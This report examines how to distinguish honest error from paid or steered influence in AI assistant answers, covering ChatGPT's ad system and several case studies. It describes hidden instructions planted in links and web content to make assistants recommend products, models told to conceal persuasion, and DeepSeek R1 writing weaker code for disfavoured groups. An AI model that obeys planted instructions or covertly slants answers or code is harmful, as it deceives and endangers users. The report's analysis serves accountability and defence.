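# Telling honest error from paid influence in the answers of AI assistants

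## How AI assistants produce answers and where money enters

An AI assistant is a conversational product built on a large language model, a program trained on a huge body of text to continue a piece of writing plausibly. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best known. The company's October 2026 announcement, *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, put ChatGPT's audience at more than 1.2 billion people a week. Some of them ask it what to buy, and since February 2026 some have also seen advertisements under its answers.

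When an assistant recommends an odd product or leaves out an obvious rival, the user cannot see why. The cause may be honest error, meaning a wrong or slanted output that nobody intended or paid for. It may be paid influence, meaning a shift in the answer that serves a commercial interest and for which an outside party gave money or another benefit to the provider, the company that runs the assistant. Other causes fall in between, such as a provider favouring its own products. Where each cause could enter depends on how the assistant produces an answer.

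### From the question to the answer

Suppose someone asks which robot vacuum under $300 copes best with dog hair.

An assistant learns most of what it can tell a user about vacuum cleaners in training, months before the user asks. The provider adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts text well, then trains it further on examples and ratings of good answers, which is called fine-tuning. Training can introduce errors by accident. The text may praise a vacuum cleaner that has since been discontinued, or include a thousand reviews of a famous brand and only four of a better one. A provider that took money could also add fine-tuning examples that always favor one brand. The preference would then be stored in the model's numbers, where a reader could not find it in any sentence. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, objects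 to ChatGPT's advertising on the grounds that, without access to the training data or the fine-tuning, users cannot audit whether someone has tilted the answers.

Before the user's question, the model receives a system prompt, a set of instructions written by the provider or by a business customer building on the model. Users normally do not see it. It sets the tone, lists the available tools and rules out some topics. An instruction to keep product lists to three items can unintentionally exclude a good fourth. A paid instruction to mention a certain brand wherever it fits would have the same effect, and it takes only one line of text. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026), a survey from the University of Michigan, cites a benchmark by Hu and colleagues (2025) that compared putting such an instruction in the system prompt with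 first writing an ad-free answer and then working the ad into it.

Prices can change weekly after a model is trained, so an assistant will often run a search to answer a shopping question. In this step, called retrieval, it fetches documents such as reviews, shop pages and product listings and gives them to the model to use in its answer. The search may return a two-year-old review, or a page about a similarly named vacuum with a weaker motor. If a seller paid to move its page up the results, the model could summarise them faithfully and still pass on a selection shaped by that payment. Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2024) designed an auction along these lines, in which advertisers compete for separate segments of an answer and the system retrieves an ad for each segment according to bid and relevance. Sellers can also influence retrieval without paying the provider. In experiments by Allouah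 and colleagues (2026), a seller who reworded a product description could shift market share among AI shopping agents.

The model then writes its answer in tokens, pieces of text about as long as a short word. For each position, it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The choice is usually partly random, so the same question can lead it to recommend one vacuum today and another tomorrow. Advertisers could pay to influence this step too. Duetting and colleagues (2024) proposed a token-level auction in which each advertiser submits its preferred probabilities for the next token and the mechanism blends them. This is all design work, and as of May 2026, Qiu and Mei knew of no publicly documented commercial system with an open auction for places inside the generated text.

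Even the strongest models make errors, partly because training rewards text that is likely or that raters liked, and a likely sentence about a vacuum's battery life can be false. Models also produce fluent answers when the training text says little about a subject or the retrieved pages disagree. If only one in a hundred of ChatGPT's weekly users got a single bad answer each week, that would make 12 million bad answers a week without any sponsor's influence.

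### The advertisement under the answer

ChatGPT's ads come from a different system than its answers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) relays OpenAI's description of the ad system. It turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place similar texts near one another, and uses them to find related ads. A language model interprets the chat and picks candidate ads. An auction, not the model, then decides which ad runs and at what price. Filters apply the advertiser's targeting and budget, enforce OpenAI's policies and check for duplicates. A final check can drop an ad that seems inappropriate or arrives too late to show.

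OpenAI's help page for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT*, describes the ad auction as second-price and weighted by relevance. The page does not give the formula, but in the usual version the system multiplies each bid by a relevance score, the highest result wins, and the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up. If one vacuum maker bids $4 a click with a relevance of 0.5 and another bids $3 with a relevance of 0.8, the results are 2.0 and 2.4, so the lower bidder wins and pays $2.50 a click (2.0 divided by 0.8). Advertisers can pay by the view or by the click, and can have the system aim for purchases. They can also supply "context hints", which describe conversations where their product might be welcome, though a hint does not guarantee a place.

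To choose ads, the system may also use the user's past chats and the ads they have responded to, if personalisation is on. If personalisation is off, it uses the current topic and a few signals such as device type and general location, according to Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*.

Errors can also occur at this step. In August 2026, MediaPost published *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows*. A placement can therefore be both paid for and a mistake, so evidence of payment does not rule out error.

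### How the main assistants earn money

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the US on 9 February 2026 (OpenAI, *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). The test covered logged-in adults on the free tier and on Go, a subscription that cost $8 a month in the US. More expensive plans have no ads, and the company let free users turn off ads in exchange for fewer messages a day. It also promised to keep ads away from users it believes are under 18 and from sensitive topics such as health and politics.

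OpenAI's advertising business grew quickly. By 31 August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), it was bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year, alongside consumer subscriptions, business contracts and developers' usage fees. By 21 October, OpenAI counted 89 countries with ads, and over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns. In November, The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reported that advertisers had started to bid through software from two outside companies, with OpenAI's own ad system still in control.

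Other providers have made different choices. The table compares ChatGPT's arrangements as of November 2026 with those that Qiu and Mei found in the other companies' official documentation in May 2026.

| Assistant | Commercial arrangement | Where paid material appears | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Ads on the free and Go tiers | Below answers; newer formats elsewhere | November 2026 |
| Microsoft Copilot | Ads matched to the whole conversation in a session | In a block below the answer | May 2026 |
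| Google AI Overviews | Ads from Google's existing search, shopping and app campaigns | Above, below and, in some markets, within the overview | May 2026 |
| Meta AI | Shopping mode; chats may inform ads on Meta's other platforms | No paid placement in the chat disclosed | May 2026 |
| Perplexity | Product cards and direct purchase | None; advertisers cannot pay to appear among related products | May 2026 |
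| Claude | Commitment to stay free of ads | None | May 2026 |

Ads can appear inside AI Overviews, the summaries that Google's search engine generates above its ordinary results. This puts them closer to the answer than ChatGPT's February test allowed. Copilot opens its ad block with what Microsoft calls an "ad voice", a passage that explains how the ad relates to the conversation. Meta, by contrast, may earn money from a chat about dog hair later, on a different app, without any sponsored text in the chat itself.

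Anthropic, which makes Claude, has gone furthest in rejecting advertising. It has committed to no sponsored links beside conversations, no advertiser influence on answers, and no product placements that the user did not ask for. This is also a promise, and users can more easily see that Claude shows no ads than that advertisers don't influence its answers.

Purchases are harder to classify than ads. Qiu and Mei list checkout or direct-purchase features at OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity. Snyder warns in *Advertising in AI Chatbots*, a June 2026 paper for the advertising industry body NAI, that the commercial relationship is less visible in affiliate and commerce arrangements than in an ordinary ad. If a provider earned a commission on a vacuum its assistant recommended, there might be no ad on the screen.

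### OpenAI's promise, and how much of it shows

OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (January 2026) promises that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you", a principle it calls "answer independence". It also commits OpenAI to optimising answers for what is most helpful to the user and to always keeping ads separate and clearly labelled.

The wording has varied a little. In remarks summarised in Search Engine Land's *OpenAI details how ads will work in ChatGPT*, OpenAI executive Assad Awan described the ads as visually and technically separate from the answers. In May, Awan told reporters that ads "do not influence the core organic model", according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026). Read literally, this claim is narrower, because a line in the system prompt or a reordered list of search results can change an answer without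 changing the model. The phrasing was probably just loose. The January version is the better standard to hold the company to, because it covers the whole answer, whichever step shaped it.

Snyder reproduced examples of ads in ChatGPT from May 2026. A Volkswagen ad appeared under an answer about the best self-driving cars. It was marked as sponsored and set apart from the text, and a line beneath it repeated that ads do not influence answers. A link led to four screens explaining that promise, what advertisers cannot see, which signals are used to choose ads and what controls the user has. A Hilton ad under an answer about sights in Washington had the same label but not the link. A menu beside it let the user hide the ad, report it, learn more about it or ask ChatGPT about it.

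Newer ad formats go beyond the card below the answer. In September OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes these as conversations with a business-sponsored agent that open after a user clicks an ad. OpenAI labels these chats as advertising and keeps them separate from ChatGPT's own answers, according to the Korean news report by 최 (2026), *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험*. In October OpenAI introduced picture ads that appear while ChatGPT is generating an image (*Building advertising for the way people use AI*, 2026). In its August statement, the company had already mentioned "more native ways" for businesses to reach users. These formats don't break the promise, but they give users more boundaries to keep track of.

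Anyone can check whether an ad is labelled, where it appears, and whether a paid account stays free of ads. People with some technical skill can also inspect the data their browser receives. AI Beat (2026), a blog summarising someone else's analysis, reported that ads arrive as separate, structured objects in the same stream as the answer's text. This is consistent with OpenAI's account of two systems whose output is combined on the page.

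The ad system uses information from the conversation to match ads, and OpenAI promises that nothing flows back into the answer. To confirm this central claim, an outsider would need to see the system prompt, the ranking of retrieved pages and the fine-tuning data, and OpenAI's users see none of these. The presence of a separate ad object in the browser doesn't show whether advertising influenced the answer above it. Outsiders can only partly check the promise to label ads, because they can confirm that the ads they recognise are labelled but could miss a paid phrase inside an answer. OpenAI reported in March that ads had no effect on its measures of consumer trust, but that finding is about how users feel. Repeated tests can reveal somewhat more, and technical records might one day prove part of the claim, but someone looking at a single answer has neither.

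Asking the assistant doesn't help much either. When a reporter at the trade publication AdExchanger asked ChatGPT why no ads were showing, it generated an explanation, with a small chart, that ads ran only on mobile devices. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the explanation was wrong.

The dog owner now has a paragraph recommending one vacuum cleaner and perhaps a sponsored card beneath it for another. OpenAI says the card did not affect the paragraph. If the recommendation looks odd, did the model make a mistake, did somebody pay, or did the slant get in some other way? Could anything on the screen show which?

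## Honest error, paid influence and the causes in between

Someone with full access to the provider's records could usually work out why the assistant recommended that vacuum. They would need to know whether anyone paid, whether anyone intended the effect, whether the provider knew, and whether the output changed as a result.

### The four questions

It matters who received the money, because a seller might pay a marketing agency while the provider gets nothing. The question about intent is whether someone intended the effect on the answer. People often intend an action without intending everything it causes, as when the three-item limit drops a good vacuum by accident. A provider can also learn of a slant months after it began. If a brand pays for a recommendation it would have got anyway, the payment had no influence.

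In clear cases the answers look like this:

| Cause | Did anyone pay? | Did anyone intend the effect? | Did the provider know? | Did the output change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | No | No | Usually not at first | It is wrong or slanted, but nobody steered it there |
| Paid influence | Yes, an outside party paid the provider | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Self-preferencing | No outside party did | Yes, the provider | Yes | Yes |
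| Third-party steering | Perhaps, but not the provider | Yes, an outsider | Usually not, and it did not agree | Yes, if the attempt works |

Honest error is the most familiar of these causes. In February 2025, Google's AI Overview repeated as fact an April Fool's joke about microscopic bees powering computers. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, treats the episode as a typical AI hallucination, a plausible falsehood that nobody set out to produce. Shao arranges inaccuracies in a ring by how much people were involved in producing them. Deliberate deception and badly written prompts involve people most, and hallucinations least. Falsehoods caused by well-meant guardrails are in between. They still count as honest error because nobody wanted the falsehoods, even though people chose the guardrails.

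None of the four questions is about who benefits, because a company can benefit from an honest error. If a model wrongly states that the battery in a rival of Brand A's vacuum lasts 20 minutes, Brand A will sell more vacuums, though it may know nothing about the error.

### Influence as a difference

To decide whether the output changed, an investigator has to compare it with something. Qiu and Mei define commercial influence as a shift, caused by an intervention in the process that generates answers, which serves an identifiable commercial interest and goes beyond what the model would otherwise have produced. They write its size as

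P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

P stands for probability and x for whatever someone wants to promote, here Brand A's vacuum. The vertical bar means "given", u is the user's preferences, and c is the context, such as the conversation so far. π is the intervention, for example a paid line in the system prompt, and ∅ means no intervention. The notation do(...) comes from the statistics of cause and effect and means that somebody sets the condition in parentheses and leaves everything else as it was.

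Suppose a tester asks an assistant the dog owner's question 1,000 times without the paid line, and Brand A comes up in 220 answers. In another 1,000 trials with the paid line, it comes up in 310. The influence is 0.31 − 0.22 = 0.09, or nine percentage points.

The "do" matters because comparing brands that pay with brands that don't can mislead. Imagine that sponsoring brands appear in 31% of answers and the others in 10%. Part of that 21-point gap may come from fame, since companies that can afford to sponsor an assistant are often well known already, with thousands of reviews in the training text. Brand A would have appeared in 22% of answers without paying, so 12 of the 21 points did not come from the payment.

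The formula also covers omissions. If x is a rival's vacuum and the paid line cuts the vacuum's appearances from 18% to 9%, the result is −0.09.

Influence doesn't depend on whether the recommendation is correct. Brand A's vacuum might be the best one for dog hair, and the nine-point difference would still be influence. A model that recommends a discontinued vacuum in 22% of answers, with or without a sponsor, gives many bad answers but shows no influence.

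Choosing the baseline is the harder problem. Even an assistant without sponsors is not neutral, because its training text already favours some brands. Qiu and Mei consider the distinction between commercial framing and the model's own bias inherently ambiguous, since both work through emphasis and omission. For a test of a paid line in the system prompt, the obvious baseline is the same assistant with that line deleted. If the suspected slant came from fine-tuning, the tester would need a second model trained without the suspect examples, and might have to guess which examples those were.

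### Four tiers of influence

Influence can take forms other than a brand name in the answer. Qiu and Mei sort it into four tiers by what the intervention acts on.

Tier 1 is product advertising, in which the assistant names a particular product. In generated code, the product could be a software library that the programmer then has to keep using and paying for.

In Tier 2, content framing, the sponsor promotes a category or a way of seeing the problem. Qiu and Mei give the example of an answer about fatigue that dwells on vitamin deficiencies because supplement makers paid for it. The effect on a single product follows from

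P(x | u, c) = Σ P(x | X, u, c) · P(X | u, c)

where capital X is a category and the sum (Σ) runs over all the categories the answer might focus on. Say the dog owner asks more openly how to keep the floor free of hair. Brand A makes only robot vacuums. It comes up in half of the answers that focus on robots and in none of the others. If 44% of answers focus on robots, Brand A appears in 22% of all answers. A trade association that pushed the robot share up to 62% would raise Brand A to 31%. That is the same nine points as before, without one extra word of praise for Brand A.

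Tier 3, behavioural redirection, influences what the user does next. The assistant might suggest a link or a follow-up question or, if it acts on the user's behalf, choose which service to call. A travel assistant that consults Expedia but never Booking.com gives Booking.com no chance of being chosen, whereas a search engine that demotes a site still lists it. Perplexity's "Sponsored Follow-Up Questions", which the company has reportedly phased out, are one of the few deployed examples.

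Tier 4 is preference shaping, in which no single answer would contain the influence. An assistant could keep presenting one brand as the sensible default over many conversations, until the user came to see the preference as their own. An assistant with a lasting memory could also store the brand as the default and apply it to every later request.

There is less evidence for the higher tiers. On framing, Qiu and Mei cite a preregistered experiment by Tohidi and colleagues (2025), in which articles written by a language model shifted readers' views on policy through selective emphasis, with the facts held constant. They found little direct evidence of commercially motivated preference shaping in a deployed assistant. They describe much of the work on Tiers 2 to 4 as closer to demonstrations of feasibility, so the tiers describe influence that money could buy, with little evidence of what it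 has bought so far.

### The same sentence, three different remedies

Paid advertising, self-preferencing and third-party steering could all lead an assistant to say the same thing about a vacuum. Qiu and Mei match paid advertising with disclosure, self-preferencing with antitrust enforcement, and third-party steering with platform security. A provider that took money knows about the deal and can label the result. A label helps competitors less if a dominant assistant keeps steering customers to its owner's shop. In the case of third-party steering, the provider may not have noticed it and so can't label it.

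There is already an industry for third-party steering. Generative engine optimisation, or GEO, means writing and placing web content so that assistants will retrieve it and repeat it. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks*, divide the technique into two parts. Some of the text imitates the many ways users might phrase a question, so that the search step picks the page. The rest influences how the model describes and ranks the product once it has retrieved the page. Companies such as Profound and AirOps generate many such texts, spread them over the client's own site and outside platforms such as Reddit, and then query the assistants repeatedly to see which mentions appear in the answers. If a chair maker hires one of these firms, none of the money goes to the company that runs the assistant.

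Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) found that adding citations, quotations and statistics to a page could raise its visibility in generated answers by up to about 40%. Nestaas and colleagues (2024) manipulated web content to make Bing 2.5 times as likely to recommend a camera. Wen and colleagues criticize most of this research for running offline and assuming that the assistant has already retrieved the doctored page. Nestaas and colleagues did query live systems, though only with pages on a restricted domain. On the open web, a page must first compete with other pages to be retrieved, so the 40% figure could overstate what a typical seller gains. The GEO firms measure results on live assistants, but they publish little about their methods.

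Some of the steering is plainly deceptive. Wen and colleagues cite a 2026 Microsoft report on "Summarize with AI" links that contain hidden instructions to recommend particular companies. They also cite an incident in China, recorded by the OECD, in which models allegedly recommended fictitious or low-quality products. But they don't regard GEO as harmful in itself. A vacuum maker that rewrites its page to make the battery life easy to find helps the dog owner. Review sites that depend on sales commissions further blur the boundary between deceptive and legitimate steering.

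Even an ad-free assistant such as Claude is vulnerable to all of this, because Anthropic's promise not to run ads can't cover what sellers write on the web pages Claude reads.

### When error and influence mix

A single sentence can contain both paid influence and an honest error. Suppose a brand has paid for a mention of its vacuum, and the model mentions it but also says it has a pet-hair filter, which it doesn't. An investigator who found the contract could easily attribute both the mention and the error to the payment, even though nobody asked for the false claim.

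Marketing text can cause an honest error with a commercial origin. If Brand A's slogans appear on ten thousand shop pages, a model trained on those pages may learn "best for pets" as something people generally say about Brand A. The copywriters meant to persuade shoppers, and nobody paid the provider or had the model in mind, so the slant is an honest error. If the copywriters had written the same words to influence assistants, the slant would be third-party steering.

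A provider can also profit from an honest mistake. Suppose its assistant overstates the battery life of a vacuum on which the provider earns a commission. An engineer notices the mistake in March. In June, a manager decides to leave it uncorrected because it helps sales. The assistant's answers are the same in June as in March, but the manager now knows about the effect and wants it.

Qiu and Mei's formula works poorly when a provider leaves an error uncorrected, because leaving a model alone is not an intervention, so the difference is zero. A better baseline might be how the provider would have responded to an equally serious error that was costing it money. Only someone with the company's internal records could make that comparison.

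### ChatGPT's suggestions to shop at Target

Real cases are messier than the vacuum cleaner example. In early December 2025, two months before ChatGPT had ads, the AI developer Benjamin De Kraker asked it about BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows. An invitation to connect Target, the American retail chain, and shop for home goods and groceries appeared below the answer. De Kraker, a paying subscriber, posted a screenshot and complained about ads, and the post went viral, as Gizmodo (2025) reported. Tangermann, in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT’s Random Suggestion to Shop at Target*, reports that another paying user got a suggestion to find a fitness class through Peloton.

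OpenAI staff replied that these were not ads. Daniel McAuley wrote of the Peloton suggestion that "there's no financial component", and said the Target one was meant to help users discover apps from OpenAI's pilot partners. McAuley admitted that irrelevant suggestions were a bad experience. On 5 December Mark Chen, the chief research officer, wrote that "we fell short" and that OpenAI had turned the suggestions off. The next day Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that any screenshots of ads were "either not real or not ads". TechRadar's *OpenAI walks back ad-like app suggestions in ChatGPT* (2025) compared the two posts and noted how differently they read.

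Outsiders could confirm that the suggestions existed and were unrelated to the questions. They also knew that OpenAI and Target had announced a partnership on 19 November. No outsider showed whether Target had paid for the placement. Gizmodo argued that OpenAI would have announced any real ads, since investors like revenue. That argument is sensible for an advertising programme but weaker for the terms of a partnership, which companies often keep private.

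The app suggestion changed what appeared on the screen, but no one showed that the explanation of BitLocker changed. OpenAI knew about the feature and meant it to promote apps, but apparently not under questions about disk encryption. The question of payment is still open, because "no financial component" does not rule out other benefits. A large retailer's app makes ChatGPT more useful and may attract other partners. On the known facts, OpenAI was promoting its own app platform and the feature misfired. But if the agreement with Target promised visibility in return for something, the suggestion was paid influence.

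### GitHub Copilot's tips about Raycast

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, is a site where programmers store code and review one another's changes. To propose a change, a programmer opens a pull request, a page with a description of the change. In March 2026 a colleague of the developer Zach Manson asked GitHub's AI assistant, Copilot, to correct a typo in a pull request. Copilot corrected it and added a line to the description recommending Raycast, a launcher app, as a quick way to start Copilot tasks. Windows Central's *Microsoft denies injecting ads into GitHub pull requests* (2026) reported that a search found the same text in more than 11,000 pull requests.

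GitHub gave two explanations that at first seem to conflict. In an official statement, vice president Martin Woodward said that GitHub had no advertisements and planned none, and that a "programming logic issue" had made a tip appear in the wrong context. But Tim Rogers, from the Copilot team, wrote that the team had been including product tips on purpose to help developers learn new ways to use the tool, and that "this was the wrong judgement call". heise's *Advertisement or tip?* quotes Rogers's post.

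The timeline in Windows Latest reconciles them. Copilot used to respond to a request by opening its own pull request, and GitHub meant the tips to appear only in those. In late March, GitHub let users call Copilot into pull requests that people had written, and the tips began appearing there too. So a bug explains where Manson's team saw the tip, but GitHub had written it deliberately.

The pages' underlying text contained a hidden comment marking the start of "Copilot coding agent tips", and the wording of the Raycast tip was the same each time. This is good evidence that GitHub's software inserted a stock message. Raycast is therefore unlikely to have planted the line, and a hidden instruction to the model is unlikely to have produced it, though programmers suggested both in the first hours. heise relayed a count of 1.5 million pull requests with tips of various kinds. As a commenter pointed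 out in pavo-etc's *Copilot edited an ad into my PR*, a thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News, Copilot had created those pull requests, so users could expect its text there. The count is therefore a poor measure of how often the bug occurred.

A commenter in the same thread, writing as a member of Raycast's team, said "we didn't know about it", and Windows Latest reported that Raycast's developers denied any advertising arrangement. The link in the tip fits the denial, since it led to GitHub's own documentation. GitHub's *Start and track Copilot coding agent tasks from Raycast* (2025) had introduced the feature, a Copilot extension for Raycast. GitHub was advertising Copilot, and the tip named Raycast because the extension was made for it. The case against payment is stronger here than in the ChatGPT case, where only OpenAI's staff had spoken, because both companies denied it and the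 link served GitHub.

Programmers in the thread argued over whether an unpaid tip is an ad. One proposed that it is an ad only if a third party pays for it. Another answered that a promotion for Microsoft 365 in the Windows start menu is still an ad, although Microsoft makes both products. The label matters less once the four questions are answered. GitHub promoted its own product, knew that it was doing so, and put the promotion in other people's text by accident. Windows Central speculated that future models trained on pages full of such tips might promote products by accident, in which case deliberate promotion would have led to honest errors.

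### DeepSeek's insecure code

The last case concerns politics rather than a product. DeepSeek is a Chinese AI company, and its R1 model, released in January 2025, is free to download. In November 2025 the American security firm CrowdStrike reported that R1 wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. Some of the flaws were easy to miss. For a request about the Uyghurs, a minority in western China, R1 built a complete, working web app, but anyone could open its admin panel without logging in. Other flaws would have been found quickly, such as payment code for a financial institution in Tibet that was not valid PHP, the programming language it was meant to be in. R1 had described that code as following PayPal's best practices.

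CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a test that combined each of 50 coding tasks with 121 descriptions of who the code was for, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. The researchers sent every combination five times, for a total of 30,250 requests per model. Another language model graded the code for security flaws. It agreed with a human grader on whether the code was vulnerable in 91% of a sample of 85. The researchers ran DeepSeek's downloadable model directly, so that no filter in the company's app could affect the results.

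The share of R1's programs that were vulnerable rose from 19% with no description added to 27.2% when the program was described as being for "an industrial control system based in Tibet". CrowdStrike called this an increase of almost 50%, but it is about 43%.

The 19% baseline may be the wrong comparison for the 27.2% request, which adds both an industrial control system and Tibet. An earlier Washington Post report on CrowdStrike's experiment, excerpted in Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors*, gave 22.8% for industrial control systems with no place or group named. If the two sets of figures are comparable, Tibet accounts for only 4.4 points of the 8.2-point difference. CrowdStrike sent each description 250 times, so those 4.4 points are the difference between 68 flawed programs and 57. If the responses are independent, chance alone would produce a gap that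 large about one time in four.

This doesn't refute the finding. CrowdStrike also reported statistically significant effects for mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, and the Post's figure for the Islamic State was 42.1%. But the headline comparison is weaker than it looks. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspected that CrowdStrike had picked its most striking results, and noted that it gave no rate for Tibet outside industrial control systems. CrowdStrike also sells security products, and its report ends with an invitation to try them. That is a reason for someone else to repeat the test, which is possible because the model is public.

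Ordinary context in a request doesn't generally make a model's code worse, which is some evidence against the idea that any irrelevant detail distracts the model and spoils its code. *SecDrift* (Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran, 2026) compared neutral requests with requests set in industries such as healthcare, defence and nuclear power, and found no significant difference across six models. Automated checks flagged 14.0% of the neutral programs and 11.4% of the industry ones. The study provides little evidence about R1, which produced code for only 43% of the prompts, and it included no politically sensitive groups.

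The explanations for R1's behaviour come from outsiders. CrowdStrike stressed that it lacked the information to determine the cause, but thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and CrowdStrike suggested that training for political loyalty had also taught R1 to associate certain names with bad things, which then affected the code it wrote. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow matter changes a model's behaviour on others. The Post listed further possibilities, including sabotage under government direction and poorer training examples from regions such as Tibet.

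R1 refused 45% of the requests on behalf of Falun Gong, sometimes after drafting a detailed plan for the work. This part of its behaviour does look like a product of policy. No outside filter was running, so the refusals must come from the model's training.

Others were more willing to infer intent. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, presented the findings as part of a threat of "adversarial influence and cyber espionage" from Chinese models. Uren quotes a Republican congressman who took the findings as proof that the Chinese Communist Party will use any tool to undermine American security.

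CrowdStrike's data don't show which of these readings is right, and the programmer in Tibet would have received the same code under either. Nothing suggests that anybody paid, and Qiu and Mei's definition doesn't apply because there is no apparent commercial interest. If CrowdStrike's guess is right, DeepSeek intended the political training but not the flawed code, so the flaws are an honest error with a deliberate cause. If someone wanted the flaws, they are sabotage.

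## Why a single answer cannot reveal its cause

CrowdStrike had 30,250 responses from DeepSeek's R1 and still could not say why some of the code was insecure. Someone who asks an assistant about vacuum cleaners has one response. The argument that one response can't settle the matter goes like this:

- An honest error and a paid instruction can produce the same words.
- The user sees only the words.
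- Someone who pays for a slant can make it resemble an error.
- A single answer is therefore weak evidence of its own cause.

The conclusion is sound, but each premise is a little too strong as it stands.

### How well the premises hold up

A language model gives at least a small probability to almost any sentence, so almost any recommendation could come from an assistant with no sponsor. An assistant can also strongly favor one brand without being paid to. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) asked three commercial models to choose among ten skincare products with the same rating, price, review count and ingredient description. One product had a real brand name and the other nine had invented names. The models chose the real brand in all 670 trials.

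AI models also make strange omissions when there is no known sponsor. In *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked six models for up to five brands in each of five product categories, 40 times per model and category. None of the models ever named L.L.Bean or Eddie Bauer for hiking jackets, or Braun or Philips for coffee makers.

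Still, even when honest error and paid influence could both produce the same words, one may be much more likely to produce them. If a recommendation ended with a discount code and a link that credited the sale to the provider, few people would attribute it to chance. The identical wording of GitHub's Raycast tips showed just as clearly that they were a stock message, but only to someone who compared many pull requests.

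Many assistants list their sources, which gives the user slightly more evidence than the answer alone. Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, collected 19,200 answers to Italian shopping questions from three AI search engines. When the engines searched the web, at least one returned source named the recommended brand in 95.5% of cases for GPT, 97.3% for Perplexity and 60.9% for Gemini, though the researchers could not check another quarter of Gemini's cases. A user who follows the links will therefore usually find the brand. But GPT sometimes chose the brand before it had retrieved any sources. In travel, 45% of its mentions of the most popular fifth of brands were of brands already named in its first search query. A source found that way supports the recommendation but does not explain why GPT made it. Similarly, checking the manufacturer's specifications can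 show that a battery claim is false but not why the assistant made it.

Economic theory gives some support to the idea that a payer can imitate error. Drugov and Troya-Martinez (2018), in *Vague lies and lax standards of proof*, model a seller who chooses how far to overstate a product on average (the bias) and how much the advice varies around that average (the noise). An authority collects reports from N buyers and finds the seller guilty if

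average error ÷ (noise ÷ √N) ≥ z

where z is the standard of proof. It is 1.645 if the authority accepts a 5% risk of condemning an honest seller. Suppose a seller overstates battery life by 5 minutes on average, and 25 buyers report. If the errors have a standard deviation of 10 minutes, the left side is 5 ÷ (10 ÷ 5) = 2.5, and the authority finds the seller guilty. With a standard deviation of 20 minutes it is 1.25, and the same lie goes unpunished.

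In this model, a seller who lies more also chooses to be vaguer. An assistant's provider would have to add less noise, because the assistant's answers already vary. Researchers have also instructed AI models to hide their persuasion, and the models did. But a payer can imitate error only by accepting less influence, because careful buyers give less weight to vague advice, and a slant small enough to pass for error shifts fewer sales.

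### How much one odd answer should change a user's mind

"Weak evidence" can be given a number with Bayes' rule, which combines what someone believed beforehand with how well each explanation predicts what they saw. The figures here are invented. Suppose there is a 5% chance that someone has paid to influence the assistant's vacuum recommendations. An influenced assistant makes an odd recommendation 60% of the time, and an uninfluenced one 20% of the time. Then

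P(influence | odd answer) = (0.05 × 0.60) ÷ (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.20) = 0.03 ÷ 0.22 ≈ 14%

Among 1,000 users in this position, 50 have an influenced assistant, and 30 of them get an odd answer. Of the other 950, 190 get an odd answer. An odd answer therefore nearly triples the probability that the assistant is influenced, from 5% to about 14%, but the assistant is still probably not influenced.

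The answer only triples the odds that the recommendation was paid for, because 60% is three times 20%. The resulting probability also depends on what the user already believed about the company. Someone who began with a 1% suspicion should now be at 3%, and someone who began at 30% should be at 56%. Both could reason correctly from the same answer and still disagree about whether the recommendation was paid for.

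A sponsor can also shrink the ratio. If the paid instruction raises the rate of the odd recommendation only from 20% to 25%, the ratio is 1.25 and the 5% suspicion rises to about 6%. A normal answer doesn't rule out paid influence either. With the original figures, it would lower the suspicion from 5% to 2.6%.

### Asking again, or asking another assistant

Three odd answers seem to be much stronger evidence of paid influence than one. If they were independent, their combined likelihood ratio would be 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, and the probability of influence would rise to about 59%.

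Three odd answers from one model are not independent evidence about their cause. If training has led a model to rate a mediocre vacuum as the best for pets, it will tend to recommend that vacuum every time. Suppose that after one odd answer, an uninfluenced model repeats it 90% of the time and an influenced one 95%. Three odd answers then put the probability of paid influence at about 15%, hardly more than after one. Repetition rules out a slip in the random choice of words, but it doesn't distinguish a paid preference from one the model picked up by accident.

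Asking a second assistant from another company is a better idea, but the two may make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

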